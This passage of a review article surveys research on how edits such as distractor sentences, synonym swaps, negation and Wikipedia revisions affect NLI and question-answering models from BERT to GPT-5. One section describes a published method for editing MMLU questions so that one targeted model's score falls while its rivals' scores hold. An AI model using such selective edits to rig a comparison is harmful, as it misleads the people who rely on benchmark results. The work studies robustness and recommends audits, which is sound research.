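Adding the 3,000 items to the training data raised accuracy on those items to 90.6%, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the model had now seen them. On a second generated set, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.9%. After the extra training, the model recognized that "There are fewer than four children present" contradicts a premise in which three children hold a boy while another boy shoots a water gun at him. The improvement is encouraging but small, and some of it may come from learning Gemini's way of making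 edits, since Gemini wrote both sets.

### Edits that lower one model's score and spare its rivals

Researchers later used automated word search to test the safety training of chatbots. The search can also be used to alter the tests themselves. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone could edit a test to lower one model's score but not its competitors'. They used the 285 development questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The models were Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

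They first ran BAE, an attack that takes replacement words from a language model, on each of the three in turn. BAE could edit the question and the instructions but not the answer options.

| Accuracy (%) | Unedited | Edits aimed at Mistral | Edits aimed at Qwen2 | Edits aimed at Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59 | 47 | 51 | 53 |
| Qwen2-7B | 74 | 68 | 52 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | 64 | 60 | 53 |

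In the table published by Dubrovsky and colleagues, the model targeted by these ordinary attacks lost 6 to 14 points more than the others every time. When the edits were aimed at Qwen2, it fell from first place to 8 points behind Llama. Dubrovsky and colleagues nevertheless call the attacks' selectivity low and say that the target seldom lost over 5 points more than the others.

A rule added later keeps an edit only if the target model answers wrongly and the other two models still answer correctly. With Mistral as the target, its accuracy fell to 46%, while Qwen2 stayed at 74% and Llama rose from 69% to 71%. Several of the other results with this rule come from college chemistry questions alone and aren't comparable with scores on all 285 questions. In a similar experiment with two sizes of Qwen2, edits aimed at the larger model lowered its accuracy from 74% to 58%, while the smaller model's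 accuracy rose from 58% to 62%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey suggests that BAE's edits often change which answer is right. Dubrovsky and colleagues rely on automatic filters to prevent this. Their extra rule, that two other models must still choose the original answer, provides some protection because those models would be less likely to choose it if the edit had made it wrong.

The experiment used only 285 questions, so a score of around 60% has a standard error of about 3 points. The smaller Qwen2's 4-point lead could therefore be due to chance, but the larger model's 16-point fall is too big for that. The models also had to answer immediately with a single letter, and larger models that reason before they answer might respond differently to the same edits. The attack also used the models' probabilities for the four options, which many companies don't reveal. A second method doesn't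 need these probabilities, because it has another model write paraphrases and learn from the ones that work. It lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 81% to 71%.

Whoever runs a comparison chooses the wording of the instructions, so an edit to them would look like an ordinary choice of prompt. Dubrovsky and colleagues recommend independent audits, test questions that change regularly, and scores reported along with how much they vary under small edits.

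## Do current language models still fail on such edits?

Later models do far better than those of 2017 and 2018 on most of the older tests, and they now make few errors on a few of them. But models fine-tuned on SQuAD still lose several points when a distractor sentence is added, and the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 often err when an edit changes the right answer. The evidence is thinnest for the newest systems. The most recent in the studies below, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, reason at length before they answer, but researchers tested them on tasks other than NLI and extractive question answering. So we can't tell from these studies how a model released in 2026 would score on AddSent or on Glockner and colleagues' word pairs.

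### BERT and its first successors

*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* is the earliest broad retest. It ran Naik and colleagues' tests on large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet in 2020. The last column gives scores for the older Residual-Stacked-Encoder for comparison. All scores are for genres in MultiNLI's training data, except those for the number test, which isn't divided by genre.

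| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | XLNet | BERT | Residual-Stacked-Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered MultiNLI | 90.0 | 89.2 | 86.0 | 74.2 |
| One misspelled word | 85.3 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 51.1 |
| "and true is true" five times after the premise | 87.5 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 48.2 |
| "and true is true" after the hypothesis | 64.3 | 71.0 | 61.2 | 47.2 |
| "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | 59.0 | 60.0 | 57.3 | 39.5 |
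| Antonyms | 63.9 | 74.7 | 64.6 | 15.1 |
| Numbers | 64.9 | 63.9 | 56.8 | 21.2 |

Misspellings and a padded premise had almost no effect on the new models any more. The models improved most on antonyms, probably because they had learned about many more words from their large training texts. But adding a tautology after the hypothesis still lowered their scores by 18 to 31 points.

It isn't clear why. Naik and colleagues had blamed lower word overlap, but the 2020 researchers found that XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points when they added "and true is true" to the hypothesis once, then rose again when they repeated the phrase. With five copies it was almost back to normal, even though each copy lowers the overlap further. The models also made different kinds of errors. With "and false is not true", most of the errors of BERT and XLNet were entailments that they called neutral, while most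 of RoBERTa's were neutral pairs that it called entailments.

XLNet and RoBERTa also had similar total scores on the number test, but they did well on different labels. XLNet got 90% of the entailment items right and RoBERTa got 89% of the neutral items right, but neither reached 74% on its other labels. This looks more like each model favoring one label than doing arithmetic.

The same researchers ran all four of Jia and Liang's attacks, here with Match-LSTM as the older model.

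| Exact match (%) | Unaltered SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 85.8 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| XLNet | 85.2 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 78.8 | 83.0 |
| BERT | 82.5 | 64.6 | 55.9 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| Match-LSTM | 60.8 | 30.0 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 52.5 |

The distractors still hurt performance seriously, though less than before. The last two columns show only that word sequences found by searching against older models transfer badly to new ones. An attacker who searched against RoBERTa itself might do much better.

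The pretrained models did worse when there were many typos. The researchers corrupted every word of the SQuAD paragraphs. RoBERTa's exact match fell from 85.8% to 46.1% when they swapped two neighboring letters in each word, and to 30.4% when they replaced one letter with its neighbor on the keyboard. With real misspellings, it scored 54.9%. The researchers suggest that the models' training text had included common misspellings. Real paragraphs don't have an error in every word, so these figures are close to a worst case.

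### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers often make language models look weaker than they are. His first example is Jia and Liang's paper. The systems they broke predate pretraining on large bodies of text, yet later papers cite the result without saying which models failed. He quotes a prize-winning 2020 paper by Linzen, one of the creators of HANS, that uses the result to support a general claim about "current deep learning systems". To show what had changed, Bowman compares the model that scored highest on ordinary SQuAD in Jia and Liang's study with two later models.

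| F1 (%) | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble, 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base, 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base, 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The error rate on both attacks fell by about half in two years. People scored 79.5% on AddSent and 89.2% on AddOneSent. ReasoNet scored about 40 points lower than people, and XLNet 10 to 12 points lower.

Bowman also found that research on models' weaknesses lags behind the models. He randomly chose ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. The median lag was nearly three years. As a result, anyone who reads widely will compare the successes of today's best systems with the failures of an earlier generation. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa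 scored 96%.

He accepts that careful analysis takes time and that researchers have reason to study a model whose failures they can reproduce, but he complains that many could have run the same test on RoBERTa or DeBERTa with little extra work. He also accepts that hype is a problem, but he doesn't think exaggerated pessimism solves it. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe researchers who say the system understands nothing, and it may ignore their warnings about bias too. Underestimating today's models also makes it harder to prepare for better ones.

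Bowman's evidence on the distractors is better than his explanation of why papers still cite the old failures. He presents underclaiming largely as a reaction to hype, but someone proposing a new defense has a simpler motive, since citing an old failure makes the new method look more necessary. A survey may just repeat an earlier description. In Bowman's table, XLNet still lost 20 points on AddSent, so a writer in 2020 could fairly have said that distractors mislead current models, though not that they mislead them as badly as in 2017. Bowman knew of no results for newer models on these sets, so he could not say how much of the loss remained.

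### The old tests on larger fine-tuned models

Gupta and colleagues addressed the question two years later, citing Bowman's complaint that researchers still used BERT as their baseline. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets that recent papers had used to study robustness. For each challenge set, they report the best score among models that reached at least 85% on the ordinary test. The table compares some of these scores with results from earlier sections.

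| Test | Earlier result (%) | Best of the newer models (%) | Difference from the same model's ordinary score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glockner and colleagues' word pairs | ESIM, 65.6 | 97.9 | +6.7 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | BERT, about 56 | 98.9 | +6.8 |
| HANS, constituent | BERT, 57 | 71.2 | −21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | BERT, about 52 | 70.3 | −21.9 |
| SNLI's hard items | ESIM, 71.3 | 85.5 | −6.6 |
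| MultiNLI's hard items, matched | ESIM, 59.3 | 88.4 | −3.0 |
| *Adversarial NLI*, round 3 | RoBERTa, 44.4 | 49.6 | −42.5 |
| AddOneSent, F1 | average of 16 models, 46.6 | 85.0 | −8.8 |
| Gan and Ng's 56 handwritten questions, F1 | BERT, 63.2 | 85.9 | −8.1 |

Each of the newer scores is the best result on that test, and they come from more than one model. A typical model, or even the best all-round one, would score lower overall. The HANS figures for BERT are averages over both the sentence pairs where a rule works and those where it fails.

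The word-pair test is essentially solved. A score of 97.9% means only about 172 errors among 8,193 pairs. Most of the pairs are contradictions, which could inflate the score of a model biased toward that label, but even if every error fell on the 1,029 other pairs, the model would have got 83% of those right. It must therefore be distinguishing synonyms from mutually exclusive words, at least for the common words in this set. Gupta and colleagues found that several kinds of model, large and small, did well on this test.

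HANS is only partly solved. The best score on its lexical overlap part, 98.9%, comes from T5-11B, a model with about 11 billion parameters, trained on SNLI. This model rarely accepts a sentence like "The doctor paid the actor" just because the premise contains the same words. The same table also lists 98.9% for all of HANS, which can't be right, because the three parts are equally large and the best scores on them are 98.9%, 71.2% and 70.3%, so no model can average more than about 80%.

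On the other two parts, models still often accept a hypothesis because it is a piece of the premise. Half of the subsequence pairs are entailments. If the best model got all of those right, its 70.3% accuracy means it rejected only about 41% of the false inferences, such as the one from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced". BERT rejected 4%, and random guessing would reject about 50%.

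This weakness seems to come partly from the training data. Gupta and colleagues also trained T5-11B on WANLI, a newer NLI dataset that they consider better in quality. The model scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test, but it did not score much lower on any part of HANS, the hard SNLI items or Kaushik and colleagues' revised pairs. When trained on SNLI or MultiNLI, the same network fell well below its ordinary test score on some of these sets. The comparison favors WANLI somewhat, because a low ordinary score leaves less room for a drop.

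Bowman repeats the objection that tests like *Adversarial NLI*, which looks like the worst failure in the table, select for a model's failures, and adds that one could do the same to people. Careful readers disagree about many NLI pairs, so a reader would score 0% on a test made up only of pairs where that reader had disagreed with the majority. Comparing models is more useful. RoBERTa scored 44.4% on round 3 after training on all three rounds, whereas the best of the newer models scored 49.6% after training only on SNLI or MultiNLI.

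### How much does a distractor still cost?

The best F1 on AddSent was 84.1%, 9.7 points below ordinary SQuAD. The sixteen systems tested in 2017 averaged 36.4% on AddSent, but the two figures measure different things. For each question, Jia and Liang counted only the model's lowest score across up to five distractors. Gupta and colleagues probably averaged over all the distractors, because their AddSent score is only 0.9 points below their AddOneSent score, whereas in 2017 searching for the worst distractor lowered scores by another 10 points.

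AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison, with one correction. Gupta and colleagues discovered that the published file contains 1,000 unaltered questions alongside 787 altered ones, and removed the unaltered ones. This confirms that about a fifth of the questions behind Jia and Liang's scores had no distractor. If we assign their losses to the altered questions alone, the sixteen systems lost

$$\frac{28.8}{0.787} \approx 37 \text{ points}$$

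and people lost 3.4/0.787, or about 4. The best of the newer models lost 8.8. So about nine tenths of the extra damage that a distractor did to models, compared with people, had gone by 2023, at least for the best model.

Rewording the question gives similar results, and models still have some tendency to choose answers from text whose words match the question. The newer models lost only 1.4 points on Gan and Ng's lightly reworded questions but 8.1 on those whose wording leads toward a wrong answer. The second set has 56 questions, so the 8.1-point drop is equivalent to four or five wrong answers.

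Adding parameters alone doesn't remove these problems. Gupta and colleagues ran 53 CheckList tests on 19 models that detect duplicate questions. All the models scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but each reached 95% on fewer than half of the CheckList tests. On some tests, a larger version of a model did 10 points worse than a smaller one. T5's larger versions were better overall than its smaller ones. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, were no better than T5-11B.

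For contrast sets, they prompted Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, with eight solved examples. It did much better on the original items than on consistency, the share of groups with every answer right. Scattered errors alone would cause some of that gap, but consistency had also improved less than ordinary scores since 2020. Consistency rose considerably on four of the datasets, but on two reading-comprehension sets, BoolQ and DROP, ordinary scores improved without a matching gain in consistency. Asking the model to write out its reasoning did not raise consistency on any dataset.

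Gupta and colleagues left out the largest models and those available only as a paid service. They also prompted Mistral-7B, but it scored below 70% on ordinary NLI and below 85% F1 on ordinary reading comprehension, too low to tell whether its errors on edited examples came from the edits or from weakness at the task itself.

### Edits that Wikipedia's editors made

Distractors and synonym swaps are designed to make models fail, so they don't show how often ordinary changes to a text mislead a model. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used changes that Wikipedia editors had made for their own reasons. They searched the revision histories of articles behind nine reading-comprehension datasets for passages and their next versions, then replaced each old version with the new one. They kept the questions the same and used only passages that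 still contained the annotated answers to at least one question.

Wu and colleagues tested 42 models. Sixteen were BERT and similar models fine-tuned on SQuAD, and the edits barely affected them. Their F1 fell by at most 1.0% on the original SQuAD and at most 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. (All changes in this study are relative, so a fall from 80 to 76 counts as 5%.) The study also sorted edits by purpose, such as correcting style, adding detail or vandalizing the text, and found no clear difference in purpose between the edits that caused errors and those that didn't. The location of the edit mattered more. The sentence with the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the harmless cases but in only 34.5% of the harmful ones.

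To see whether newer models share these errors, researchers ran an exhaustive search for edited passages that misled the sixteen models, then gave those passages to the other models. In the scores below, an answer counts as correct if it contains the expected words anywhere.

| Right answers (%), original → edited | Set from SQuAD, 234 questions | Set from SQuAD 2.0, 442 questions |
|---|---|---|
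| GPT-4o | 93.2 → 85.9 | 80.1 → 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0 → 83.3 | 51.6 → 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.3 → 81.6 | 80.5 → 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 → 73.9 | 61.3 → 55.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 53.4 → 50.0 | 32.8 → 23.5 |

All five models lost accuracy, although none of them had been used to choose the passages. The loss did not consistently rise or fall with model size. On the first set, Qwen2.5 lost 13% with 3 billion parameters, 8% with 7 billion and 12% with 14 billion.

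Wu and colleagues conclude that the newest models inherit the errors of the older ones, but the evidence for GPT-4o is weak. Its score on the first set fell by the equivalent of 17 questions. When people checked 210 harmful edits to SQuAD 2.0 passages, they could no longer find the right answer in 14% of cases. If the same share applies to the first set, about 33 of its 234 questions are now unanswerable, which is enough to account for GPT-4o's whole loss. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B lost 32 questions each. Those losses are harder to explain this way, because each model would have to fail on nearly all of the unanswerable questions and on no others.

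Wu and colleagues then applied unselected Wikipedia edits to the other seven datasets and tested 13 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The average loss was about 4% on BoolQ, 5% on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and 9% on TyDi QA. It was 11% to 13% on the three sets from *Beat the AI* and 22% on DROP, whose questions often require counting or subtraction.

The DROP figure is the most striking and probably the least reliable. Suppose a passage lists field goals of 30 and 37 yards, and the question asks for the difference. If an editor corrects the 37 to 38, the right answer changes from 7 to 8, but the edited passage would still pass the filter as long as a 7 appears somewhere in it. The human check covered only SQuAD 2.0, where this problem is less likely because the answer is a phrase in the text. This part of the study did not include GPT-4o.

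Wu and colleagues retrained several of the BERT-like models on passages with either natural edits from Wikipedia or thirteen kinds of artificial change to characters and words. Training on the artificial changes also made models more robust to the natural edits, in some cases more than training on natural edits did. This suggests that the artificial attacks have some relevance to ordinary use.

### Spelling and negation in prompted models

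FLUKE, the test suite by Otmakhova and colleagues, covers the most recent models. It doesn't include NLI or extractive question answering, but its edits are similar to those in earlier sections: misspellings, replaced words, swapped subjects and objects, and added negation. Its score *U* is the percentage of items for which an edit changes the model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Each score is based on about 100 items, so differences of a few points mean little.

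| *U*, lower is better | Misspelling, average of all models | Negation, average of all models | Misspelling, GPT-5 | Negation, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whom a pronoun refers to | 5.5 | 24.4 | 7.1 | 22.4 |
| Finding names in a text | 5.0 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| Following instructions | 5.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 | 23.0 |
| Math word problems | 0.8 | 12.8 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

Negation was much harder than misspelling on three of the four tasks, both for GPT-5 and for the other models. The averages for the first two tasks include fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and T5 models. On negation in the pronoun task, GPT-5 did only slightly better than the older BERT, scoring 22.4 to BERT's 25.5 (lower is better). It improved much more on sentence structure, scoring 9.5 to BERT's 35.8 when an edit turned an active sentence into a passive one.

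Replacing words is the edit closest to Glockner's test and to synonym attacks, and the results are mixed. FLUKE replaces words with synonyms, broader or narrower terms, idioms and invented words. These edits hardly mattered on math problems, with an average of 1.8. On pronouns, the prompted models scored between 9 and 18, and the three fine-tuned models between 3 and 8. FLUKE's edits differ too much from Glockner's pairs for direct comparison, but the results suggest that a large model isn't automatically safe against replaced words.

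GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 were more robust on average than the other prompted models on math and pronouns, but not on following instructions. They were less robust on finding names, where DeepSeek R1's average of 13.0 was well above BERT's 7.4. Otmakhova and colleagues report that both were about as brittle as the fine-tuned models on detecting contradictions in a dialogue, the task most like NLI. They also found that telling GPT-5 the text had been edited, and what kind of edit it was, brought no consistent improvement.

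The measure may raise some of these scores. In the name-finding task, foreign names were usually easier to find, and *U* counts each such improvement as a failure. In the instruction task, a model writes a new text every time, so it might satisfy an instruction once and miss it the next time even without an edit.

### Math problems with altered wording

The math task shows most clearly which edits matter and how their effect varies with model size. Its grade-school word problems come from GSM8K, and only the final answer is scored. Otmakhova and colleagues gave the same edited problems to three sizes of Llama 3.1.

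| *U* on math problems | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Replaced words | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| A word added with "and" or "or" | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 13 tests | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

As models grew from 8 to 70 billion parameters, most kinds of edit lost most of their effect, but negation did not. Results improved little beyond 70 billion. The largest model's average was slightly worse, although with so few items that may be chance.

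Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that larger models handle surface edits better, but not deeper changes of meaning. Their results also fit another explanation. In the math and instruction tasks, negation is the only edit that can change the right answer, so a model might handle "not" well in general and still fail here because it repeats the solution to the original problem. In the terms used for the older attacks, large models have become much less oversensitive but remain overstable. Separating the two explanations would require testing other edits that change the answer, such as changing a number or replacing "fewer" with "more".

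A third possibility is that the negated problems are harder. Otmakhova and colleagues checked that each could still be solved, but a problem about the apples that Ana did *not* sell may need an extra step. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, scored 7 and 9 on negation, against 15 to 18 for the other three models. Such reasoning seems to help, whichever explanation is right.

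These edits are also milder than AddSent. They add a word or phrase or change the tone, but none adds a sentence designed to look like part of the calculation. GPT-5's scores of 0 to 4 on everything except negation therefore don't show that it would ignore a misleading number.

### Have the models already seen the tests?

SNLI, SQuAD and their altered versions have been on the public internet for years, and developers train large models on text collected from it. A model may therefore have been trained on the test questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. Wu and colleagues list contamination as a possible flaw in their results on large models and leave measuring it to later work. Even BERT was trained on Wikipedia, which supplied SQuAD's passages but not its questions.

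Flan-T5's developers deliberately trained it on the training portions of all but one of the datasets in Gupta and colleagues' contrast-set experiment. Those portions don't include the test items, but training on them still teaches a model each dataset's patterns, including its shortcuts. This makes Flan-T5's low consistency stronger evidence of a weakness, because the model failed on near-identical variants even after training on the same kind of question.

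Contamination doesn't always make a model look better. Its effect depends on the edit:

- If the edit preserves the answer, memory helps. A model that remembers "John Elway" from SQuAD can resist the sentence about Jeff Dean without comparing it with the question, and so looks more robust than it is.
- If the edit changes the answer, memory hurts. The model gives the remembered answer to a question that now has a different one, and so looks less capable than it would on a fresh problem.

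Large models show this pattern on math problems, where they do well on edits that keep the answer and badly on negation. Otmakhova and colleagues attribute the negation failures to memorization. They may be right, but a model that has never seen a problem could also overlook a "not" because most problems of that type don't contain one. Testing the model on newly written problems, each in a plain and a negated version, would help distinguish these explanations. If negation caused just as many errors on these problems, memory of the test could not be the reason.

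For the older sets, contamination mainly limits what a high score can establish. A model that scores 98% on AddSent might have learned to compare each sentence with the question, or its training data might have included the test set. Testing it on new distractors for new paragraphs would settle which, and AddSent's procedure makes these easy to produce. Failure on AddSent today would still show a weakness, perhaps a worse one than in 2017, because the model might have seen the answers in training.
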